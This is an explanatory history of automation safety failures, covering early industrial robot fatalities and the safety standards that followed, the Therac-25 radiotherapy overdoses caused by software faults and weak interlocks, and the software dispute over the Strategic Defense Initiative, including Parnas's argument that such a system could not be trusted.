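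The missing barrier was a lockout, which keeps machinery switched off while somebody is inside. Litton, the manufacturer, had supplied one. Litton alleged that Ford had let Williams in while the lockout was off and without the training Litton provided. No court ruled on this allegation. His family said the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury found Litton liable and awarded $10 million. The two sides then settled for less, and Litton admitted no fault.

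Litton tried to recover the settlement money from Ford, but the Michigan Supreme Court rejected its claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (1989). State law shielded employers from most damages claims over workplace injuries, and Ford had never expressly agreed to cover Litton's losses. Ford therefore paid none of the settlement, even though it controlled the lockout from day to day. The ruling gave manufacturers a strong reason to design systems that would stay safe even if a customer ignored the lockout.

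### Kenji Urada, 1981

In July 1981, Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old worker at Kawasaki Heavy Industries' plant in Akashi, Japan, entered a prohibited area to repair a robot, and its arm pinned him against a gear-cutting machine. *Homicidial robot* (2020), a blog's copy of a 1981 news report, attributes this account to the local labour standards bureau.

Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues (1982), in *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA*, probably describe the same accident, although they do not name the victim. They worked at the Japanese labour ministry's industrial safety institute. In their account, the worker noticed a fault in a shaving machine, a tool for finishing gears. He turned off the switch that linked it to its robot, made the adjustment by hand and turned the link back on. The robot, which had been waiting behind him, extended its arm fully and crushed him against the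 machine.

Urada may also have had to get past a fence to reach the robot. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) lists four deaths in Japan. In one, a repairman climbed over a safety fence and a robot pushed him into a grinding machine. In another, a worker restarted a robot before he was clear of it, and it crushed him against a planer. Both descriptions resemble Urada's death, so the list may include it twice.

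The 1982 newspaper article *Beware of robots!* repeats a report that a robot in a Japanese car factory had gone berserk and killed a man. If the man was Urada, the report is misleading, because according to the safety institute, the robot received its normal signal and made its normal movement.

### The Michigan die-caster, 1984

The third victim, a 34-year-old man, worked for a Michigan company that made parts by forcing molten metal into moulds. A Unimate robot took each casting out of the machine, cooled it in a tank and put it into a trimming press, in a 27-step cycle that lasted about a minute. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's workplace safety research agency, sent investigators a month after the accident.

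According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, the robot had a safety rail with an interlocked gate, but there were gaps of 32 inches (81 centimetres) at one end of the barrier and 19 inches (48 centimetres) at the other. On 21 July 1984 the man climbed the rail or walked through a gap. Because he did not open the gate, the interlock did not stop the robot. He had an air hose with him, and colleagues thought he had gone in to clear scrap metal off the floor. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, from NIOSH's parent agency, the CDC, adds that another employee usually did that job, with the robot on hold.

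The back end of the robot pinned the victim against a steel pole that was meant to stop the arm if it went out of control. The robot stalled against his chest but kept pushing because it had not finished its programmed movement. A man at the next machine could not see him, but heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Workers struggled to move the robot with its teach pendant, the hand-held box used for programming, and the director of manufacturing finally freed him with a pendant from another robot. The victim died five days later of brain damage. X-rays showed no broken bones, which suggests the steady pressure did more harm than the blow.

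NIOSH concluded that the man's behaviour may have been the major cause. About three weeks earlier he had finished a week of training, in which he was warned not to go in, and colleagues had told him to stop doing it. But the training and warnings were not working, and a fence across the gaps, which the company put up after his death, would have been a simple remedy. Neither he nor the managers had noticed the space between the pole and the back of the robot, which Sanderson and colleagues regard as a new hazard created by a safety device. Perrow had already criticised safety devices in much larger systems for creating new hazards.

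The CDC called this the first documented robot death in the United States, although Williams had died five years earlier. Investigators may not have known of his case, or may not have counted the Flat Rock vehicle as a robot, since the industry's definition required a reprogrammable manipulator.

### Why a stationary robot is dangerous

A worker can usually tell whether a drill or a saw is running. A robot is harder to judge because it often stands still in the middle of its work. Kawaguchi and colleagues list seven ways in which a robot can come to a stop:

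- Somebody presses the emergency button.
- Somebody presses the pause button.
- The robot detects a fault.
- The robot runs out of control and hits a limit.
- The robot is waiting for a signal, for example that the next part has arrived.
- The program has ended.
- The robot is holding one position as part of its task.

A robot that is waiting for a signal or holding a position is still running automatically and will move again without a person starting it. To someone standing beside it, it may look switched off.

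One Japanese worker saw a defective part on a conveyor. The loading robot above it was not moving, so he climbed up and began to lift the part off. This probably tripped the switch that signaled the robot to proceed, and the arm came down on his back. In another case, a man entered a welding robot's area to explain the machine to two colleagues, and an operator pressed the start button without checking the area.

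Both men and the worker at the shaving machine had reason to think the robot would stay still. Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that even a slow arm can trap a person if it comes from behind.

On a large production line the emergency stop halted everything, so workers tried to clear small faults while the robot was between movements. Early robots failed often. In a 1981 survey that Kawaguchi and colleagues cite, about three-quarters of robots ran for less than 1,000 hours on average between failures, or roughly six weeks of continuous work, and more than a quarter ran for less than 100 hours. Unreliable robots were dangerous because they sometimes moved unexpectedly and because their faults kept bringing people within reach. One car factory recorded more than ten unexpected movements a year, including one in which an arm shot upwards when somebody turned off its hydraulic power.

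The Michigan death fits this pattern less well. Colleagues had seen the victim inside while the robot was running, so he may have relied on his own timing more than on the robot staying still. NIOSH still drew the general lesson for training courses: "If the robot is stopped, don't assume that it will remain stopped." The court records do not show whether the vehicle that hit Williams had paused first.

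Sanderson and colleagues found that the Michigan victim and the four Japanese victims were all experienced workers who went in to correct a problem and broke or bypassed a safety measure. In each case, the robot then struck the worker from behind and crushed them against other equipment. Five deaths are a small sample, especially if one was counted twice, but they suggest that experience offered little protection.

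### What the accident surveys counted

Surveys of less serious events show that people were often at risk when the robot was not doing its normal job.

| Survey | Cases | Normal operation | Teaching, setting up, manual running or repair | Other or not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, near misses | 18 | 4 (22%) | 12 (67%) | 2 (11%) |
| Sweden, injuries | 36 | 14 (39%) | 15 (42%) | 7 (19%) |

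The Japanese figures come from Kawaguchi and colleagues and the Swedish ones from Sanderson and colleagues. The Swedish accidents are split almost evenly between normal operation and repair or programming, but robots spend much less time in repair and programming. If those jobs took up a tenth of a robot's hours (an invented figure), their hourly accident rate would be nearly ten times the rate in normal operation.

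Kawaguchi and colleagues thought even the 22% was high for an automatic machine. They attributed this to the robots' limited abilities, which meant people had to keep helping them.

American publications described the Japanese cases inaccurately. The CDC and Sanderson and colleagues call them injuries, but the Japanese researchers call them near misses. Sanderson and colleagues also describe unauthorised entry as an important factor, but the CDC's figure for it is 11.2%, or two of the 18 cases. In Sweden the figure was about 5%.

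The Japanese survey weakens the case for blaming the workers. Faults in the robots caused about half of the near misses and people caused the other half, but many of the people involved had to be close to the robot to do their jobs. In 1985 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour, attributed most robot accidents to human error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*.

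The danger of robots is hard to compare with that of other machines. An earlier Swedish survey found 15 accidents in 30 months among about 270 robots, or one a year for every 45 robots. The Swedish investigators considered this low, but Kawaguchi and colleagues noted that power presses, the worst machines in Japanese factories, had a slightly lower rate of one accident a year for every 50 presses. They admitted that conditions in the two countries differed. Neither survey counted the injuries that robots prevented by taking over dangerous work.

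### The first rules

In late 1982 Kawaguchi and colleagues complained that Japan had no rules for using robots safely and that each factory relied on its own judgement. In 1983 the labour ministry issued binding regulations with separate rules for three situations. While a robot was running, the employer had to keep people away from it with a fence or something similar. For inspection and repair, the employer had to stop the robot, lock the start switch and put up a notice. During teaching, the robot needed power while somebody stood beside it, so the employer had to set procedures and a speed for the work, ensure the robot could be stopped at once, and prevent anyone else from operating it.

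The American documents were advisory. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert issued five months after the Michigan death, recommended interlocked gates, with sensors as a backup in case somebody crossed the barrier elsewhere. It also recommended barriers around posts, more space around the robot and instruments for diagnosing faults from outside. If a worker had to go within the robot's reach, the alert advised having a second person ready to turn it off.

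The robot industry's association published a voluntary national standard, R15.06, in 1986. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American regulator, issued guidelines a year later. According to Atlantic Training (2018), OSHA feared that injuries might increase without "adequate guarding and personnel training". OSHA did not make a separate regulation for robots and continued to rely on its general rules for machinery.

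These rules and the later editions of R15.06 rely on four main protections. The simplest is a **fence**. Sanderson and colleagues preferred a high chain-link fence to a rail, which warns people but does not stop them. They thought a fence alone was not enough, because workers sometimes climb over it. They also reported a trend in some European countries towards less guarding, on the theory that barriers create a false sense of security and that workers should learn self-discipline. The Michigan death gives little support to that theory, because the victim had plenty of warnings and only a partial barrier.

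An interlocked gate has a switch that cuts power to the robot's motors when somebody opens the gate. Closing it should not restart the robot, since a person may still be inside. Some Japanese factories used a safety plug, which a worker had to pull out to open the gate. If he kept the plug in his pocket, nobody could start the robot's automatic operation while he was inside. These interlocks detected an open gate or a missing plug, but not a person who came in another way. They were normally electrical switches, whereas the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine relied on software for some of its interlocks.

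Reduced speed protects people who teach the robot, provided they are watching the arm and have somewhere to go. A draft of R15.06 required every robot capable of dangerous movement to have a slow speed, but Sanderson and colleagues noted that nobody had established by experiment what speed was safe. Later editions set a limit of 250 millimetres a second. If a programmer takes one second to notice a wrong movement and step away, the arm travels 25 centimetres at that speed, compared with 1.5 metres if it is moving at 1.5 metres a second.

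An **enabling switch** on the teach pendant allows the robot to move only while the programmer holds the switch, like the observer's switch in the HERMIES-III tests. But a frightened person may grip harder instead of letting go. Later editions of R15.06 therefore required a three-position switch, which allows movement only in the middle position and stops the robot if the programmer releases it or squeezes it hard.

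The enabling switch works only in teaching mode, so it would not have helped the Michigan victim, who entered with an air hose in his hand while the robot was running automatically. Stopping a robot also does not always free someone it has trapped. Sanderson and colleagues suggested programming robots to reverse when they met an obstruction, and one American manufacturer had already developed a system that did this.

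### When people and robots share the floor

Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) analysed robot accidents in Japan and found that the most common cause was people entering a robot's working area for maintenance or inspection. AIHA's *NIOSH to Research Health, Safety Implications of Occupational Robots* (2017) reports 61 robot-related deaths in American workplaces between 1992 and 2015.

Wanda Holbrook, a worker at another Michigan factory, was inspecting faulty machinery when a robot struck her in the head and killed her. Her husband argued in his lawsuit that the robot should never have been able to reach the place where she was working (Khoury, *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker*). If so, a fence around the whole line would not have protected her from the robots in neighbouring sections.

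Separating workers from a robot is even harder when the robot moves around. An employer can fence off a storage area like the one at Flat Rock, but not every corridor that a delivery robot uses. CDC's *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker* concludes that isolating workers can no longer be the main protection against mobile service robots, which often share the workers' space. Kawaguchi and colleagues foresaw part of this in 1982. They left driverless vehicles for a separate study and argued that robots would eventually have to detect people and respond safely.

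Engineers now have two main ways to keep people safe around a robot without a fence. One is to use sensors that measure how close a person is, so that the robot slows down or stops before contact. If the system takes half a second to detect someone and stop the arm, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres before it stops. If the arm also moves 0.3 metres towards her, the robot must begin to react when she is at least 1.1 metres away. In a busy aisle, the robot would stop constantly. The other way is to limit the robot's speed and force so that contact does not injure anyone, but this also limits the work it can do.

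The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, appeared in a revised edition in early 2025, and the American R15.06 adopted the changes later that year. The main changes were:

- The standard now includes the requirements for robots that share a space with people, which had been in a separate technical specification.
- It refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because safety depends on the whole task. A gentle arm is still dangerous if it holds a knife.
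- It states the required safety functions more explicitly and sorts robots into classes with different requirements.
- It covers cybersecurity where an intruder could interfere with a safety function.

The revision also renamed one kind of stop "monitored standstill". The robot's motors keep their power, but a safety system checks that the arm stays still and cuts the power if it moves. This gives some protection to a person who approaches a paused robot, provided the system keeps the robot in that state until she has left. The revised standards still mainly cover industrial arms, and mobile factory robots have separate standards.

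## The Therac-25 radiation overdoses

The Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with radiation, relied on software for many of its safety checks, whereas factory robots had electrical interlocks. In six known cases between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They had to infer much of how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had developed the software because they could not get detailed information about it.

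### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons and used them in two ways. For tumours near the surface, it sent the electrons straight into the patient, and magnets swept the narrow beam back and forth to spread it over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target, which converted the beam into X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then made the X-rays uniform. The filter absorbed so much radiation that the X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much beam current as the electron mode.

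The equipment for both modes sat on a turntable. One position put the scanning magnets in the beam's path, and another put the target and filter there. A third put a mirror there so that a light could show the operator where the beam would strike. The beam was supposed to stay off in that position.

The machine was dangerous when the turntable's position did not match the beam. If it produced the X-ray current without the target and filter in place, electrons went straight into the patient at about 100 times the current used for electron treatment. Without scanning to spread the beam, they also struck a very small area. Simulations of one accident produced doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, across about a centimetre. A typical treatment dose is about 200 rads.

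| Date and place | Estimated dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000 rads | The patient lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 rads | She died of her cancer in November, but would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower | She recovered after surgery, with a minor disability |
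| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 rads | He died five months later |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 rads | He died three weeks later |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 rads | He died in April, already terminally ill with cancer |

These doses are uncertain, because hospitals that reproduced the faults on their own machines measured very different amounts.

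An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same two modes and the same basic hazard. AECL and a French company, CGR, built it by adding a computer to an older machine that could work without one. The Therac-20 kept the older machine's mechanical interlocks, and independent circuits monitored the electron beam's scanning.

AECL designed the Therac-25 around a computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. The program both moved the turntable and checked its position using signals from three small switches. One person wrote the program over several years, reusing some routines from the earlier machines. When lawyers later asked AECL employees about the programmer's education and experience, none could provide any information.

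### The edit that the program missed

On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. This was a common slip, because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to accept the other entries. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she turned it on.

She had done all this in less than eight seconds. Leveson and Turner explain what the program was doing in that time, though they warn that AECL's description of the fault leaves some questions unanswered:

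1. When the cursor first reached the bottom line of the screen, the program set a flag to show that the prescription was complete.
2. A data-entry routine read the mode as X-rays and looked up the beam settings for it.
3. The routine then began to set the magnets that bend the beam inside the machine. This took about eight seconds, because there were several magnets and the program paused for each one.
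4. During a pause, the program was supposed to detect any edit and start again with the new entry. But it looked for edits only while a certain marker was on, and it turned the marker off at the end of the first pause. It missed any edit made during the later pauses.
5. Another part of the program, running at the same time, read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
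6. The data-entry routine finished setting the magnets, found the prescription marked as complete and let the treatment go ahead with the X-ray settings.

The beam was now set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, and the program apparently never compared the two.

In an invented example with four magnets and a two-second pause for each, the program starts again with the right settings if the operator corrects the mode after one second. If she corrects it after five seconds, the screen shows "e" but the beam keeps the settings for "x". Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two activities finishes first.

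The fault was hard to find, and AECL's engineers could not reproduce it in a day of testing after the March accident. After the second Tyler accident, on 11 April, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They discovered that the fault depended on the speed of editing, and Hager practised until he could type fast enough to cause it at will. AECL's engineer reproduced it only after Hager told him to work quickly. A skilled operator was therefore more likely to trigger the fault than a beginner or a careful tester.

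The Therac-20 contained the same software error. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that his machine blew fuses up to three times a week whenever new students began to use it. After he heard about the accidents in Tyler, he traced the blown fuses to certain unusual ways of editing the prescription. These edits triggered the error, but the independent circuits stopped the beam from turning on.

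This is unusually direct evidence for keeping hardware interlocks, because the same programming error caused deaths on one machine and blown fuses on the other. But an interlock that works can also hide a software fault. The fuses had been blowing since the centre acquired the machine, and nobody had traced the problem to the software. A designer who then removes the interlock may wrongly believe that the software has been working correctly.

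### The counter that returned to zero

The second documented fault caused the accident at Yakima on 17 January 1987. The operator had turned the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable to the treatment position, and he turned on the beam.

While the machine was getting ready, a setup routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. Another routine checked the turntable's position and blocked the beam if the position was wrong, but it skipped this check whenever the counter was zero.

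The counter occupied one byte of memory, which can hold only 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 returned the counter to zero, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator gave the command during one of those passes. The machine fired the full 25 MeV beam with the mirror in its path and no target or scanning, and the mirror scattered the electrons over the patient's chest.

Ordinary testing could easily miss such a fault. Under the simplifying assumption that each "set" command has an independent 1 in 256 chance of coinciding with a zero, a tester who tries the command 100 times has a 68% chance of never seeing the check fail. AECL repaired the fault by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero value on every pass, instead of adding one.

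An official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices, thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause. Leveson and Turner agree that software probably caused it, but they think nobody can establish which errors caused the first three accidents.

### Why operators pressed "proceed"

After the first exposure at Tyler, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine listed this as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. The operator's manual did not mention the malfunction codes.

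The screen also showed that the machine had delivered only 6 of the 202 units of radiation requested, but the patient had received roughly a hundred times his prescribed dose. The sensors could not measure such a concentrated burst accurately, so they gave a low reading. The display was as misleading as the valve light at Three Mile Island, and it made the operator more likely to give more radiation.

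The Therac-25 could stop in two ways. A "suspend" required the operator to reset the whole machine, but after a "pause" the operator could press the P key to continue with the same settings, up to five times. During one treatment, the machine stopped with Malfunction 54, which the program treated as a pause, so the operator pressed P. The patient had felt a shock and was getting up from the table when the beam hit him again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, and she learned that something was wrong when he pounded on the door.

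At Hamilton, the operator had pressed P four times, with the screen showing "no dose" after each attempt.

Both operators were following normal practice. A therapist at another clinic counted an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and most stops were unrelated to patient safety. The Tyler operator had also learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. Her trust matched her experience, as Muir recommended for automatic aids, but she had almost never seen the dangerous fault.

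Early operators complained that typing in the whole prescription took too long, so AECL, the manufacturer, let them press return to copy the settings already made in the treatment room. Operators could then enter the settings with a quick series of returns, which removed the check that retyping had provided.

### A manufacturer that ruled out overdoses

Soon after the first accident, Tim Still, the physicist at the Marietta hospital, asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, the company's engineers told him it could not. AECL later said that nobody had reported the accident to it before the patient sued, and mentioned only that Still had asked "some rather odd questions".

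After the Hamilton overdose, AECL suspected that one of the turntable's switches had briefly failed. Its engineers could not reproduce the failure, and the company admitted that it could not be certain of the cause. It nevertheless redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that its analysis indicated an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000.

This claim misled the staff at Yakima a few months later. When a patient developed a striped burn on her hip, they considered whether chemotherapy, the slotted trays that shaped the beam, or her heating pad had caused it. They even X-rayed the pad to compare its wires with the stripes. They did not believe the machine was responsible, partly because they thought AECL had just made it much safer. When they wrote to the company, it replied with two pages of reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury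 and added that there had apparently been no similar cases.

AECL told Hager much the same after the first overdose at Tyler. According to him, its staff said they knew of no other accidents, although the company had investigated the Hamilton accident the previous summer. They suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. An independent engineering firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital began using the machine again on 7 April. The second Tyler patient received his fatal dose four days later.

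Each hospital had to judge its own accident as if it were the first. American law at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. Users heard about accidents at other hospitals mainly by talking to each other.

### The hazard analysis

AECL had analysed the machine's hazards in March 1983 using a fault tree, the method FenPac later used for the robot at Three Mile Island. AECL excluded programming errors from the analysis, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It assumed that computer errors come from faulty components or random disturbances, such as a stray particle hitting a memory chip.

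The tree still had boxes for the computer, with very small probabilities:

| Event | Probability in the analysis |
|---|---|
| Computer selects the wrong energy | 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion |
| Computer selects the wrong mode | 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250 million |

AECL's report did not justify either number. The numbers might be reasonable for random hardware faults, but the Tyler fault happened whenever somebody edited the prescription in a certain way at a certain speed.

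For a rough comparison, the hospital at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident. If each had 33 treatments, the number planned for the March patient, the two overdoses there came in about 16,500 treatments, or about one in 8,000. Tyler was the hardest-hit site, so the rate for all eleven machines was lower, and AECL's figures may not have been per treatment. But the gap between Tyler's rate and AECL's figures is far too large for these differences to explain.

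Leveson and Turner suggest how AECL might have arrived at its factor of 100,000. A switch of this type typically fails about once in 100,000 uses. If the new design can cause an accident only when both a switch and another protection fail, an engineer can multiply the two probabilities and get a very small number. The calculation is invalid if the accident can happen in another way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the switch gives a wrong position once in 100,000 treatments and a software error skips the check once in 10,000:

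- The original risk is 0.00001 + 0.0001 = 0.00011.
- With a switch system that is 100,000 times as reliable, it is 0.0000000001 + 0.0001, which is still almost exactly 0.0001.

The total risk has fallen by about 9%, but an analysis that leaves out the software would show a 100,000-fold improvement for the same change.

AECL's later analysis, completed in 1988, did include software, but the analysts assigned the same failure rate to every kind of software error. Leveson and Turner compare this to assuming that every part of a car is equally likely to fail. The analysts were more cautious in other respects, and did not assume that other software would limit the harm if a software fault started an event. An outside consultant also inspected the code and could not be highly confident in the parts that controlled scanning and beam energy, so AECL added interlocks there that did not depend on the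 computer.

### Safety and reliability

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist then at the University of California, Irvine, surveyed the general problem in *Software Safety*, published in June 1986, between the Tyler accidents and the last one at Yakima. She defined reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function for a given time under given conditions, and safety as freedom from accidents. She argued that a system can have either one without the other, though engineers often treat them as the same.

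A radiotherapy machine that fails to start every second morning is unreliable, but it does not burn anyone. A machine can also meet its specification exactly and still hurt someone, because the specification left out a dangerous situation. Reducing the total number of failures may therefore improve safety very little if the lethal ones remain.

Leveson also argued that safety is a property of the whole system. A program can injure someone only through the equipment it controls, such as an electron beam, so nobody can judge its safety from the code alone. She argued that engineers should start with the hazards, such as high current with no target in place, and work backwards to every combination of hardware, software and human action that could produce them. They should then design the system to stay safe even when the software is wrong.

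The Therac-25 supports most of this argument. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her later book *Safeware*, calls the software highly reliable because it had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. By rough figures, more than 99.98% of treatments at Tyler involved no overdose. AECL took such a record as evidence of safety, but at a few thousand treatments a year, that rate of overdoses would eventually kill someone.

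The Therac-25 could stop 40 times in a day, so "highly reliable" is a generous description. It reliably avoided overdoses until the first accident, but its frequent stops annoyed operators and taught them to press P to proceed. Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety still holds, but here poor reliability made the machine more dangerous.

The case for looking at the whole system is stronger. The same editing error was harmless in the Therac-20, so whether it killed anyone depended on more than the code. Repairing one error also did not make the machine safe. AECL devised a correction for the Tyler fault in 1986, but a different fault killed the next patient.

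Both errors were basic, and competent programming might have prevented them. AECL had little documentation and did little testing of the program's separate parts. Its quality assurance manager told hospitals that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Leveson and Turner say that better methods were necessary, but they argue that complex software will always contain another error. They also point out that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors, because most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, which even a perfect programmer would reproduce.

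Radiotherapy is also an easy case for hardware backup, because turning the beam off is nearly always safe and a doctor can make up a missed dose later. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state, as was clear when the propeller device on the Nord 262 acted on a healthy engine. Leveson's principle applies to aircraft too, but their designers cannot satisfy it with a circuit that cuts the power.

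### What the regulators required

Canada's radiation regulator asked for the most important changes before the first death at Tyler. In November 1985 it told AECL to make the machine suspend treatment after a dose-rate fault, which would have removed the operator's option of pressing P. It also asked for an independent device to check the turntable's position, as a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended in September. AECL reduced the number of times an operator could press P from five to three but did not install the device.

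The FDA had allowed the Therac-25 onto the US market after AECL showed that it was substantially equivalent to an existing product. Such a comparison can easily miss a change from hardware to software interlocks, because the treatment looks the same.

After the Tyler overdoses, AECL first told hospitals by letter to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts, without giving a reason. In May 1986 the FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard, declared the machine defective and demanded a plan to correct it. AECL revised its plan five times over the following year. At one point its test results appeared to show that the repair for the editing fault did not work, and AECL explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

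The machines stayed in use during most of this process. AECL's quality assurance manager admitted that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the 1987 accident at Yakima, but nobody had installed them yet. After the Yakima accident, in February 1987, the American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the Therac-25. A ban the previous spring would probably have spared the last patient the overdose, but it would also have interrupted treatment for people with cancer. Leveson and Turner think science alone cannot settle when to withdraw a device that also saves lives.

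The final plan of July 1987 included these corrections:

| Correction | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|
| A hardware circuit stops the beam after a single high pulse, independently of the software | Any overdose caused by a high-current beam |
| The beam cannot turn on unless the turntable is in a treatment position, and a separate sensor shows where it is | Yakima in 1987, and probably Hamilton |
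| An interlock confirms that the target and filter are in place for X-rays | Both Tyler accidents |
| Every dose-measurement fault suspends treatment, and the operator must enter all the settings again | The repeated exposures at Hamilton, Tyler and Yakima |
| Clear messages replace the numbered malfunctions | The decision to continue at Tyler |

AECL also had to repair the two known faults, make 23 other changes to the software and revise the manuals. The single-pulse circuit is the most valuable of the required changes because it can stop the beam even if nobody has identified the fault. The old system needed three high readings in a row and took 0.3 seconds to stop the beam, which was long enough for a massive overdose.

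Ed Miller, who directed the FDA's standards enforcement division, later wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem. He was confident only that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. Leveson had argued for this kind of assurance.

Manufacturers have not generally adopted that approach. Leveson's *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years after the accidents, reports that software often replaces standard hardware interlocks in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear power plants and weapons. Where a hardware backup remains, software often controls it, so a single programming error may disable both the main system and its backup.

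## The dispute over automated missile defence

On 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed a missile defence and asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", to find out whether this was possible. The defence would have had to work the first time anyone used it, whereas AECL could correct the Therac-25 after an accident. The dispute over SDI's software was about whether people can trust an automatic system that they cannot test in realistic conditions.

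### A few minutes to hit a missile

The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985*, a report by computer specialists who advised SDI's managers, divides a missile's flight into three main phases. During the boost phase, which lasts several minutes, the rocket's hot exhaust makes it easy to find. The missile then releases a carrier that sends about ten warheads, and possibly decoys, onto separate paths. These coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. When they re-enter the atmosphere, the air slows the light decoys, which exposes the warheads, but the defence may then have only 40 seconds left.

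Hitting the missile early is therefore best, while one shot can destroy ten warheads. This would require weapons in orbit, and a weapon with a range of 2,000 kilometres covers only about 2.5% of the Earth's surface. If all the missiles rose from one place, more than 97% of the weapons would be out of range.

*A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* (Adams, 1990) describes a system that would have to handle thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys in about half an hour. Computers would combine the sensor readings, predict each object's path, separate warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether it had hit. No human staff could do this by hand. A Pentagon study estimated that the program would need 6 to 10 million lines of code.

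Supporters insisted that a person would stay in charge. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defended the programme in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989). It wrote that a human commander would have to authorise the system to open fire and could shut it down. The commander would not check the thousands of decisions that followed. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, opening fire would be at level 5, where the machine waits for approval, and choosing individual targets would be at about level 7.

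A commander would have to approve an interception quickly. The Heritage Foundation put the boost phase at four or five minutes, but Borning (1987) wrote in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that the system would have to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch. The two figures are compatible, because the weapon also needs time to reach the missile. If the boost phase lasts 240 seconds, the computers take 60 seconds to confirm the launch, and an interceptor takes 125 seconds to fly 1,000 kilometres, the commander has 55 seconds to decide. If she takes longer, the defence can still fire at the warheads in space, but it has missed its easiest targets, the missiles in their boost phase.

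### Parnas's argument

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, was one of nine specialists on the panel that became the Eastport Study Group. He resigned on 28 June 1985, after attending its first meeting. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight essays he sent with his resignation letter. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had no general objection to weapons research, so his opponents could not easily attribute his resignation to politics.

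He began with a difference between software and most other engineering. If a shelf holds 10 kilograms and also holds 20, an engineer can safely assume that it will hold 15, because small changes in the load cause small changes in the shelf. Software lacks this continuity; the Therac-25's program, for example, checked the turntable correctly on 255 passes and skipped the check on the next. A program can also be in far more states than anyone can test, and it lacks the repetitive structure that lets engineers test one part of a computer chip and trust its many copies. Engineers can therefore learn little from a few successful trials about the cases in between.

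Parnas then listed features of missile defence that made this problem worse:

1. Programmers have to build in assumptions about the enemy's missiles and decoys, for example to filter noise out of the sensor readings. The enemy can change its missiles and decoys on the day of the attack.
2. The attack may destroy or jam any part of the network. Parnas had seen software cope with lost equipment only where engineers could predict the likely failures, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity and a late answer did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold.
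3. Nobody can test the whole system realistically before the war it is meant for. Even small changes to the software of a military aircraft require test flights, and errors still appear in combat.
4. Nobody can repair the program during a war that lasts 30 to 90 minutes. The armed forces relied on such repairs, and sometimes flew programmers out to ships by helicopter.
5. The computers have to meet strict deadlines, but programmers cannot work out the heaviest load in advance because it depends on the attack.
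6. The system would be larger than any before it, and different organisations would keep changing its sensors and weapons.

He concluded that the United States would "never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". He meant that the program might work, but nobody could have good grounds for relying on it.

Parnas also considered technologies that might rescue the project, including expert systems, which DARPA's Strategic Computing programme was promoting. He thought expert systems were even less trustworthy than ordinary programs. Their developers add a rule whenever they find a case the old rules do not cover, so the system's behaviour becomes hard to predict. The method also needs a human expert to copy, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

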